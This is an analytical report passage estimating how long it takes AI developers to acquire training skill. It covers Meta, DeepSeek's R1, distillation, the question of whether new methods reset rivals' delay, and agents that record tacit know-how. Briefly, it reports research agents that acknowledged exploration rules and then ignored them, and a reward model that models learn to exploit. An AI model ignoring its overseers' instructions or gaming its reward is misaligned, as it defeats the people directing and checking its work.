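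Meta is a better test because it already had plenty of chips and years of experience with large models. Yet Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, had a disappointing reception, and Meta had no new flagship model for another year. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Meta put Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

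Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1, with a range from 151.5 to 163.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February scores 155.3, and the best OpenAI model from March scores 157.7. Meta was therefore about two months behind, whether the lag is counted from the release of Opus 4.6 or estimated by converting Muse Spark's 2.6-point gap with OpenAI's model into time.

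About ten months passed between Meta's hiring of the recruits and Muse Spark. Subtracting three months for the training run leaves at most seven for learning everything that Meta's staff had lacked. The recruits brought both written methods and unwritten skill, so the seven-month limit applies to a rival that can hire the leader's people, and one that can't might need longer.

Meta's year before Muse Spark also counts against the view that computing power matters most. If chips and competent engineers were enough, Meta would not have fallen so far behind. But Meta may have lacked secrets, better data or good management rather than skill, and new leadership could have fixed the management without any transfer of skill. The public record doesn't show whether Meta's old team would have needed more than ten months or less if it had received the leading developers' files instead of new colleagues.

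Some rich companies never came close to the leading AI developers. In January 2026, Apple agreed to base its own models on Google's Gemini, although it could have afforded as many chips as anyone. Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models but have also invested billions in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they had less reason to try hard. These three companies may be failures that a record of successful followers leaves out, but none of them clearly made an all-out attempt and failed for lack of skill.

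### Skilled people without the files

A team that leaves a leading laboratory to found a company takes its skill with it but has to leave the code behind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and several of them had worked on GPT-3. By December 2021, Anthropic had published experiments on a language model with 52 billion parameters, just under a third of GPT-3's size. It released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

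For these people, $S$ was close to zero at the start, at least for models like GPT-3. They still needed about a year to build a company, obtain chips, write new code and train a smaller model. Most of this work would not have slowed a well-resourced thief. Even so, their experience suggests that rewriting the code and rebuilding the data take long enough that stolen files could save a skilled team months of work.

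Anthropic's later success is weaker evidence for the value of the founders' skill, since the company also raised enormous sums and hired many other people. Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company, shows how little skill may do without that money and staff. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced it in February 2025 with a team that included several senior colleagues from OpenAI. Its first product, launched in October 2025, lets customers adapt open models built by other developers. The company may have chosen this business for commercial reasons, or because it did not yet have the computing power to train a leading model.

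*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) includes "nuggets of practical know-how" among AI developers' secrets. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, adds that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one company or country to another. If so, few laboratories have kept much skill entirely to themselves. This would help explain why several American companies have stayed within a few months of each other, and would mean that the leaders' staff are less exceptional than they may seem.

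### Developers short of chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot are in the opposite position to Meta, with able engineers and few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 in Epoch AI's data and took an estimated $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 and took about 11 times as many, although Epoch AI describes the GPT-5 training estimate as speculative.

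If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the months between the two releases would account for a threefold saving in computation. The other factor of about four must come from distillation, luck or Moonshot's own efficiency. A team that lacked training skill would normally need more computation than the leader to get the same result, so these numbers are no evidence that Moonshot lacked skill. But they cover only the final run, and Moonshot might have wasted a lot of computation on failed attempts that nobody outside the company knows about.

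Several Chinese developers have also reached about the same level. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) noted that a growing number of them were competing for the lead within China. In Epoch AI's scores for April 2026, the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI are within 1.7 points of each other, or about six weeks of progress at the leader's pace. If the necessary skill were rare and slow to acquire, one of them should have pulled ahead. But companies that all distil from the same American models might reach a similar level however skilled they are.

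### How distillation can hide missing skill

American developers have published some evidence of how much their Chinese rivals distil. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Toner calls this the most detailed of the reports on distillation that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released. The figures depend on Anthropic's own judgement of which exchanges were attempts at distillation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

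Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into a smaller model, so the three companies could have used Claude's answers for much of their post-training. But they still had to do the pre-training themselves, and that is where mistakes take longest to discover. A leading developer pre-trains its models on trillions of words, and even if each exchange produced 10,000 words, the total would be only 160 billion.

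People who have studied distillation disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models (Finding 3). Toner told the Senate in April that public information doesn't show how much distillation contributes, and that it is unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. She points to the ability of Chinese researchers and to other ways of getting information from American developers, such as hacking and insiders. In 2023, for example, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology.

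Toner's view is easier to defend, since nobody has published a measurement that would support the committee's finding. A model's pattern of strengths might show signs of distillation. American companies restrict what their models will do for hackers, so a model that depended on their answers for its training should be weakest at hacking. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. But CAISI found the reverse pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the American models on hacking than on capabilities overall.

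A rough calculation shows how much the answer matters for $S$. Suppose American developers have $k$ times as much computing power and distillation makes the follower's training $d$ times as efficient. If better methods and more chips together multiply a developer's effective computing power by $g$ each year, the part of the lag that resources and distillation leave unexplained is

$$L - 12\,\frac{\ln(k/d)}{\ln g}.$$

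80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and it puts $L$ at 6.5 months. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure for the gain in efficiency (tenfold) by RAND's figure for growth in the computing power of leading training runs (fivefold) gives a $g$ of 50. If distillation triples efficiency, 1.4 months of the lag remain. About five months remain if it raises efficiency tenfold, which is more than Epoch AI thinks likely.

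The result changes little with the rate of progress. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, $g$ falls to 15 and the two remainders become −0.9 and 4.4 months. A negative remainder means that the chip shortage explains more than the whole lag, after the allowance for distillation. Using CAISI's lag of eight months instead of 6.5 adds 1.5 months to every remainder, so the remainder is at most about seven months.

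This remainder includes the time lost to unknown methods and to the training run, so $S$ should be smaller. But the ratio of 16 is for two countries, not two companies, and Axios reports that Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips through smuggling. If the ratio leaves out some of these chips, the true ratio is lower, and missing methods and skill account for more of the lag.

### What the cases imply for the skill delay

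Meta and the Chinese developers are the most informative cases, because Meta was a well-resourced rival and the Chinese developers have had to reach a similar standard with little help from the leaders' staff. Both cases are consistent with no skill delay, and both rule out one much longer than seven months unless distillation helps more than the calculation assumes. The upper ends of the ranges in the table are limits, so the true delay could be well below them.

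| Case | Held roughly fixed | What varied | Skill delay implied | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2023–2025 | Ample money, then ample chips | New company without a rival's files | 0–16 months, or 0–4 counted from its first large data centre | Low. The long count includes building the company, and the short one leaves out a year of practice. |
| Meta, 2025–2026 | Money, chips and experienced engineers | New leaders and researchers hired from rivals | 0–7 months | Moderate for a rival that can recruit, low for one that can't. |
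| Apple, Amazon and Microsoft | Money | Effort, chips and reliance on other developers | No range | Very low. None clearly made an all-out attempt. |
| Anthropic's founders, 2021 | Skill from work on GPT-3 | No files, and few chips at first | No range, since they already had the skill | Useful only for the time that other work takes, about a year. |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Skill from OpenAI | Less computing power and a different product | No range | Very low. It may not have tried to match the leaders. |
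| DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers | Able engineers | Few chips, with help from distillation | 0–7 months | Low to moderate. The result depends on how much distillation helps. |

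## Whether each new training method resets the barrier

Developers have changed their training methods several times since 2020. A change can make part of everyone's experience useless, and at first only the people who developed the new method have practised it. The skill delay $S$ may therefore have been much longer just after a change than in the months covered by the 2025 and 2026 gaps.

One account, which we can call *steady decline*, is that $S$ shrinks every year whatever the method, because more engineers have trained large models and their tools keep improving. The other, *reset*, is that $S$ jumps when the method changes and then shrinks as rivals practise. The two accounts lead to similar forecasts when methods are stable and differ most just after a change, when a stolen recipe would also be most valuable.

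### From o1 to R1

The change to reasoning models is the best documented. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems.

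OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to keep a competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train on the reasoning.

On 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) put a model called R1-Lite-Preview online and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. About a week later, Alibaba released the weights of a small reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Such claims were open to doubt because many earlier challengers had scored well on tests but disappointed their users. But on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper.

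| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1, as reported in September 2024 | o1, version of 17 December 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9% | 45% | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51% | 73% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

R1 did less well outside mathematics and programming contests. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 answered 30 percent of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 47 percent for o1, and scored 53 percent on a code-editing test, compared with 62 percent for o1. So DeepSeek had matched the new method's main results but not o1's performance on every kind of task.

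Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* asked how a small company could catch up in months on techniques that had taken OpenAI's researchers years. One reason is that DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. It had nearly finished V3, a strong conventional model, and had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, early in 2024. The new stage of training was also short. The main runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, less than 12 days in total.

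DeepSeek still lost some time on approaches that failed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's paper, gives the reasons for two of the failures:

- DeepSeek tried to reward each step of the model's reasoning. It was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and a second model that did the judging would teach the first to exploit its mistakes.
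- DeepSeek also tried tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as programs for chess and Go do. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves. A limit on the search could leave the model stuck with poor answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train the model that was supposed to guide the search.

If OpenAI also rewarded only correct final answers, a leaked sentence saying so might have let DeepSeek skip these experiments. It would have been a short secret of the kind Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe, which DeepSeek could have learned without practice.

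DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI researchers thought so, according to media reports cited in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training text from the web included AI-generated answers. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not be certain whether R1 had copied such examples, but he thought other teams' replications showed that the recipe probably worked well enough without them.

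### Which starting date to use

The lead that OpenAI had over DeepSeek was anywhere from one month to more than a year, depending on the starting date.

| From | To | Length | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of OpenAI's "Q*" project, November 2023 | R1 | 14 months | How long OpenAI had the method before a rival released an equal model |
| Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | R1 | 130 days | How long a rival needs once it knows that the method works |
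| o1's version of 17 December 2024 | R1 | 34 days | How far apart the companies' available models were |
| R1's paper, January 2025 | ByteDance's replication | 8 weeks | How long a team needs with most of the recipe |

The longest interval, 14 months, depends on a footnote by Buck and Anders. They infer that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months from the fact that Q* had existed since at least November 2023. But an early version of Q* may have been much weaker than o1, in which case OpenAI's real lead was shorter than 14 months. Skill also doesn't explain most of that time, because other companies could not practise a method they did not know about or did not yet believe in.

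Buck also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method. If so, the method stayed secret for ten months despite that assumption.

The 130 days are more useful for estimating $S$. Subtracting the 12 days of training leaves just under four months for programming, preparing data, trying approaches that failed and making up for any missing skill, so $S$ was at most four months. DeepSeek had worked on reinforcement learning for mathematics before September 2024, so this limit applies only to a rival with a similar head start. Most well-resourced rivals would have one, since they run their own research teams.

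The 34-day interval, which Lockwood gives as one month in his notes on *DeepSeek-R1*, understates OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had already reported in September that the unreleased o1 scored 74 percent on AIME. The December version was better, but most of the improvement over GPT-4o was at least four months old when R1 came out.

Anthropic may have followed much faster. A note by Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, $S$ was close to zero for a rich and experienced rival, and we can learn almost nothing about $S$ from the release dates. But it is only a rumour, and Anthropic may have been working on something similar for a long time.

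### Opening gaps after four changes of method

One case can't show a trend, so the table below compares reasoning models with three other changes. For each, it gives the number of months from the first prominent release to the first comparable model from another developer, and to the first comparable open-weights model.

| Method | First release | First comparable follower | First open follower |
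|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pre-training | GPT-3, May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), August 2021: 14 months | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022: 23 months |
| Chat models trained on human feedback | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude (Anthropic), March 2023: 3 months | Llama 2-Chat (Meta), July 2023: 8 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek), November 2024: 2 months | R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025: 4 months |
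| Long-running agents trained by reinforcement learning | Deep research (OpenAI), February 2025 | Kimi-Researcher (Moonshot), June 2025: 5 months | Tongyi DeepResearch (Alibaba), September 2025: 7 months |

The gap shrank sharply over the first three changes, as steady decline predicts, and then grew again with agents, as reset predicts. But with four cases, a different choice of dates or models can easily change the pattern:

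- DeepMind had trained Gopher within seven months but did not publish it until December 2021. Counting from training dates halves the first gap.
- OpenAI had described training on human feedback in January 2022 with InstructGPT, ten months before ChatGPT. Counting from then, Claude took nearly 14 months and Llama 2-Chat nearly 18. Few companies were in a hurry before ChatGPT became popular, however.
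- Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview could count as the first open reasoning model, which would cut that gap from four months to under three.
- Agents have no single starting date. The entry in the table covers agents that search the web and write reports, and developers were training agents for programming at about the same time.

The delays in the table also depend on the number of competitors, because the table records only the fastest follower. The fastest of many will usually be quicker than the fastest of a few, even if nobody has become more skilled. If followers' times were independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 12 months, for example, the fastest of three would take four months on average and the fastest of ten would take 1.2 months. Many more developers could train large models in 2024 than in 2020, which probably explains part of the apparent decline.

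Slow followers are easy to overlook for the same reason. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*, Meta formed special teams to study and imitate R1. Meta also had far more chips than DeepSeek, yet it did not come close to the leading models again until Muse Spark in April 2026, 15 months after R1's paper. Management problems or poor data may explain the delay just as well as missing skill does, but a record of first followers omits Meta's delay entirely.

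Comparing one developer's gap before and after a change is a better test of whether a new method resets the barrier. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and in DeepSeek's own comparison it beat GPT-4o, released that May, on most tests. DeepSeek was therefore about seven months behind with the old method and four months with the new one. If the new method had reset the barrier for DeepSeek, the gap should have widened. It may have narrowed because DeepSeek could try reinforcement learning in runs of a week or so, while pre-training takes months.

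The test gives some support to the view that agent training reset the barrier. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 almost three months further behind on long simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, than on short hacking tasks. The gap was therefore longest for the newest kind of work. UK AISI's overall gap on hacking also narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, as one would expect after a reset. But a steady decline in the barrier could also have caused that narrowing, and the gap may be longer on long attacks simply because they require larger models.

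### Aschenbrenner's forecast of the next method

In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, three months before o1-preview, Aschenbrenner forecast what amounts to a strong version of the barrier resetting. He expected developers to overcome the shortage of training text with a "next paradigm" of reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data, which would be as important as the invention of large language models. He thought open models were fairly good only because researchers had until recently published nearly everything, and he now expected "far more divergence" between companies, between countries, and between open and closed models. He therefore forecast an American lead of years if the secrets stayed safe, but thought that without better security the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

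He was right about the method, since reinforcement learning produced the next large gain and the leading companies did not at first publish how they used it. But he overestimated the lead, unless theft explains DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1's main results about seven months after he wrote. DeepSeek then published its recipe. Epoch AI also finds that open models have trailed by a roughly constant amount, and the gaps of four to eight months in 2026 are far shorter than the years he expected.

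The forecast applied only if American laboratories kept their secrets, so someone could defend it by arguing that they had not. An attacker had read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, rumours about Q* had circulated since that November, and DeepSeek could have learned from insiders, though no public evidence shows that it used stolen information. The clearest leak was OpenAI's own announcement, which showed every competitor that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and a company can hardly sell a new kind of model without revealing that much.

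The ten months before the announcement fit Aschenbrenner's argument better, because no other company released a comparable model in that time. A developer that used a new method only internally might therefore keep a long lead, at least until competitors learned that the method worked. But if OpenAI had waited longer, other companies might have found the method themselves, since researchers had already published several papers on training models to reason.

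His view has further support from Tang Jie, a founder and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, whom Epoch AI quotes as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But Epoch AI expects that American spending on data centres could cause this, so a wider gap would not by itself show that secrets or skill had become more important.

### What carries over to a new method

How far $S$ jumps depends on how much of the old skill remains useful, and much of it did when DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek started from V3's trained base model and reused part of V3's data for tasks such as writing and translation. It ran the new training with DualPipe, a schedule it had developed to keep V3's chips busy, and used V3's ability to predict several words at once to generate answers faster. Finding faulty machines, saving checkpoints and removing test questions from the data take much the same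 work with either method.

Some of the new skill had no close equivalent in pre-training. OpenAI noted in its announcement that the constraints on scaling up this kind of reinforcement learning "differ substantially" from those of pre-training. DeepSeek's paper gives several examples of what engineers had to learn:

- *Judging a run.* In pre-training, engineers watch the loss. In reinforcement learning, a rising reward can be a bad sign. When DeepSeek used a second model to reward helpful answers, the reward kept rising while the results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.
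- *Setting limits.* DeepSeek found that the cap on how far one update can change the model was crucial. A low cap made the model worse because many words then had no effect on training, and a high one could make training unstable.
- *Choosing answer lengths.* After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers. Both its scores and the length of its answers jumped.
- *Checking answers.* The system has to run code or compare results while it trains, which can leave chips waiting. DeepSeek arranged for these checks to run alongside other work.

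Most of these lessons can be written in a line or two once someone has discovered them. A thief who stole complete files would get the settings, but not necessarily the ability to choose new ones for a different model.

Agents require more practice because each attempt takes longer. DeepSeek reported that it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results took too long. R1 therefore scored only 49 percent on a standard test of fixing bugs, up from V3's 42, while its score of 80 on the AIME math exam was about double V3's 39. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek planned to fix this in its next version and did not expect building training environments for tool use to be hard.

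A rival can't learn all of this from a leader's outputs either. Epoch AI thinks companies with few chips will probably still have to build their own training environments and run reinforcement learning themselves. Leaders may also know which efforts are not worth making. Buck believes OpenAI's staff learned long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A rival without that knowledge could waste months on the wrong experiments.

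### A toy model of resets

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the frequency of changes affects the average delay. Suppose that $S$ jumps to $S_0$ months at each change of method and then halves every $h$ months. If changes come every $T$ months, the average delay is

$$\bar S = \frac{S_0\,h}{T \ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-T/h}\right).$$

If the opening delay is 12 months and halves every six months, the delay averages 4.1 months when the method changes every 24 months and 6.5 months when it changes every 12. The last column of the table uses an opening delay of four months, the upper limit from the R1 case.

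| Months between changes | Average delay, opening at 12 months | Delay just before the next change | Average delay, opening at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

Faster change raises the average delay because rivals have less time to practise each method before the next one arrives. The average can also be a poor guide to how well rivals' lack of skill protects a company today. If methods change every 24 months and the delay starts at 12 months, a thief faces the full 12 months right after a change but less than a month just before the next one.

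The reasoning case contradicts an initial delay of 12 months, at least for a team like DeepSeek that already knew some reinforcement learning. If $S$ had been 12 months on the day OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek could not have matched it in just over four months. If $S$ had instead jumped to 12 months in November 2023 and halved every six months, it would have fallen to 3.8 months by the announcement, slightly less than the time DeepSeek took. But rivals would then have had to learn the skill while OpenAI was keeping the method secret, perhaps through their own research.

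The half-life is also a guess, and it depends partly on whether anyone publishes. DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by releasing its work for review, the referee Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature*, in a report reprinted by Scientific American, that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* called R1's training the standard reference for building reasoning models. If DeepSeek had also kept its recipe secret, each follower would have had to learn many of the same lessons alone, and $S$ would have fallen more slowly.

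The model also assumes that every change is equally disruptive. DeepSeek's gap narrowed with reasoning models, so $S_0$ may be close to zero for a method a team can test in a week, though it may be much larger for one that needs months of training before engineers can see a mistake.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The next change of training method will be the best test of whether the barrier resets. If the barrier is declining steadily, a follower that was six months behind just before the change should be no more than about six months behind just after it, not counting any time the leader kept the method secret. If the barrier resets, the gap should widen noticeably and then shrink. Researchers would have to follow the same developers throughout, using private tests of both old and new skills. A combined index can hide a wider gap in the new skills if followers are still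 catching up on the old ones.

Developers' internal records could be more informative than release dates. If a company counted the large training runs it abandoned, and teams that had stopped failing with the old method had a burst of failures after each change, that would be good evidence that new methods reset the barrier. The records would also have to show why the runs failed, because researchers try riskier ideas when a method is new, and that alone could raise the number of failures.

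Hiring provides another test. Suppose two similar companies adopt a new method from the same published recipe, but only one hires engineers who have already used it. If a new method resets the barrier, the company that hired them should have a large advantage in the first few months and a much smaller one a year later. If its advantage is small from the start, the engineers' experience with the method added little to the recipe.

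## Whether documentation and AI assistants are steadily shrinking the barrier

If the skill delay $S$ is steadily declining, one likely cause is that developers keep writing down what earlier teams learned by trial and error. Fully open projects now publish most of what they know about a training run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of models, was built on Megatron-LM, a free training framework, and its developers released the code, data and checkpoints for every stage. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes with training-loss curves that show newcomers what a healthy curve looks like for those designs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the settings and data mixtures for a model trained on AMD chips, which could help a rival that can't use Nvidia's. Meta's earlier OPT logbook records how engineers dealt with failures during a large run. A well-resourced rival can afford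 to rerun such work, though *Puro-2B* (2026) points out that small research groups often can't.

Most developers of open-weight models publish much less. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model releases and found that all 14 fully open ones included training code, but none of the 27 open-weight ones did. Only two of the 41 adequately reported how long development took, which would be especially useful for estimating $S$. More documentation also may not shorten the delay much. Meta had GPT-3's published settings in 2022 but still seems to have needed a lot of trial and error.

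A thief would get records that even open projects may not release. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes its released code from internal logs that record the run "at a level finer than the code can express".

### An agent that recovers what papers leave out

AI assistants could shrink the delay further by working out what nobody wrote down. *What Papers Don't Tell You* presents PaperRepro, an AI agent that reads a research paper and writes working code for it. PaperRepro has a separate way to recover each of the paper's three kinds of tacit knowledge:

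- *Relational knowledge, found in related code.* Five AI reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code by how useful that code would be. The agent then sorts the components of the best ones into those it can reuse, those it has to adapt and those it must write from scratch. For recommendation and time-series papers, over 70 percent of the first draft came from earlier projects.
- *Somatic knowledge, found only by running the code.* The agent runs its draft, reads the error messages and training logs, and compares its scores with those in the paper. It edits the code and tries again until the results are close enough or it runs out of attempts.
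- *Collective knowledge, found across a community's implementations.* The agent reproduces whole groups of papers with similar code and looks for patterns that recur in about half of the group or more. It keeps those that also improve its results on a separate set of papers. In one example, the first round of practice produced basic engineering rules, the second produced training tricks and the third produced ideas about design.

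The researchers let the agent practise on 191 papers and tested it on 40 newer ones about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. If the official code scores $x$ and the agent's code scores $y$, the gap between them is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|x-y|}{\max(x,y)}.$$

Code that doesn't run scores zero, so its gap is 100 percent. PaperRepro's average gap was 10 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier system using the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was below 10 percent on seven of the ten types of task, but reached 25 percent on detecting anomalies in time series.

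To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Part removed | Gap on recommendation papers | Gap on time-series papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% |
| Analysis of related code | 22% | 25% |
| Patterns from groups of papers | 37% | 39% |
| Selection of relevant papers | 44% | 48% |
| Feedback from running the code | 50% | 52% |

Running the code mattered most, and a rival with plenty of chips can run stolen code as often as it likes, at least when runs are short. But some of the effect probably comes from ordinary debugging, because a single crash can produce a gap of 100 percent. The agent also knew what score to aim for. A rival repeating the leader's last run with stolen code would know this too, but one training a new model would not.

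The patterns from groups of papers are better evidence for steady decline. Without them, PaperRepro did slightly worse than the best earlier system, whose gaps averaged 33 and 36 percent in these two fields. PaperRepro also stored the patterns as notes that other language models could use, which put practice that individual papers had left unstated into a file anyone could copy. The notes improved the results of all four models tested, and notes made with a smaller model helped larger ones.

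### Whether judgement can be written down

Reproducing a published result is easier than open-ended research, because someone has already shown that the method works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to a leading AI conference but had not yet made them public. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for renting chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

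The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

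Most of the problems came from poor judgement. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

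Kirgis and colleagues tried to write down some of the judgement the agents lacked. In trial runs, the agents had committed to an approach too soon, so the researchers added rules about how long to explore. The agents acknowledged the rules but later ignored them. The researchers also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' setup by studying the earlier failures. Its changes were sweeping, were based on single examples, and did not fix the main problems.

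These agents' failure to make good use of written advice doesn't prove that judgement can't be written down. A well-resourced rival employs experienced engineers, who might get far more from the same notes.

Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. But nearly all the same failures appeared when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software.

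The agents' success at engineering matters more for $S$ than the rejections do. For its first run, a rival with the leader's recipe mainly has to get a known method working, which is closer to what the agents did well. The leader has already found a good research question, so poor judgement would hurt the rival more once it had to improve on the recipe.

### Know-how that agents put into files

Lohn told the congressional commission in April 2026 that AI agents may make know-how easier to steal. Companies and governments are reorganizing their institutional knowledge so that agents can use it. Experience that engineers used to carry in their heads therefore ends up in digital files, and a hacker can copy a larger share of the knowledge the organization depends on. Lohn doesn't estimate how large that share is.

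*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), a post by an OpenAI engineer, describes how a team of three, later seven, built a software product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team's AI agents could not see chat threads or colleagues' memories, so the team moved that knowledge into the same repository as the code. The repository also holds plans, logs of decisions and a list of known weaknesses. When an engineer criticizes a piece of work, the team turns the comment into documentation or an automatic check. A thief who copied the repository would learn many of the engineers' reasons as well as their choices.

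The team found that one big instruction manual soon went out of date, so it switched to an index of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. An agent regularly looks for entries that no longer match the code. A thief would also get more up-to-date documents as a result. But Lopopolo warns that other projects may not get the same results without similar investment, and says the team is still learning how to encode human judgement. The project was also ordinary software, which gives engineers much quicker feedback than a large training run.

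A decline in the skill delay $S$ matters most to a company's security when it comes from records that only the company has, because private records make theft more valuable in a way that public ones may not. The invented rival described earlier needs 12 months without the leader's files and saves only one month by stealing them, because its skill delay is six months. If the leader's internal records reduce that delay to three months, the theft saves four months. If public documentation had taught everyone the same skill instead, the rival might have needed only nine months without the files, and the theft would still save just one.

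### How much work laboratories say their models do

A company is likely to record more of its know-how as it gives more work to agents. The available figures come from the companies themselves and are hard for outsiders to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic now has trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

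In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's figures show how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's safety does not mention this.

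Anthropic's two figures are compatible if writing code was only part of the job. When a tool makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the speed of the whole job becomes

$$v = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Lopopolo estimates that his team needed about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. If agents also make writing research code ten times as fast, but research as a whole goes less than twice as fast, then coding must have taken up less than 56 percent of the original time. The rest would include reviewing code, deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. A rival's agents could likewise speed up much of its programming without saving much time on these other tasks.

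### Where the decline might stop

Working with agents takes skill too, and much of it may also go unrecorded. Someone has to decide which tasks to hand over and when to distrust the results. Lopopolo's team made slow progress at first because its agents lacked the necessary tools and structure. In a post-training test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Engineers learn this skill with practice and may have to relearn some of it when a new model comes out.

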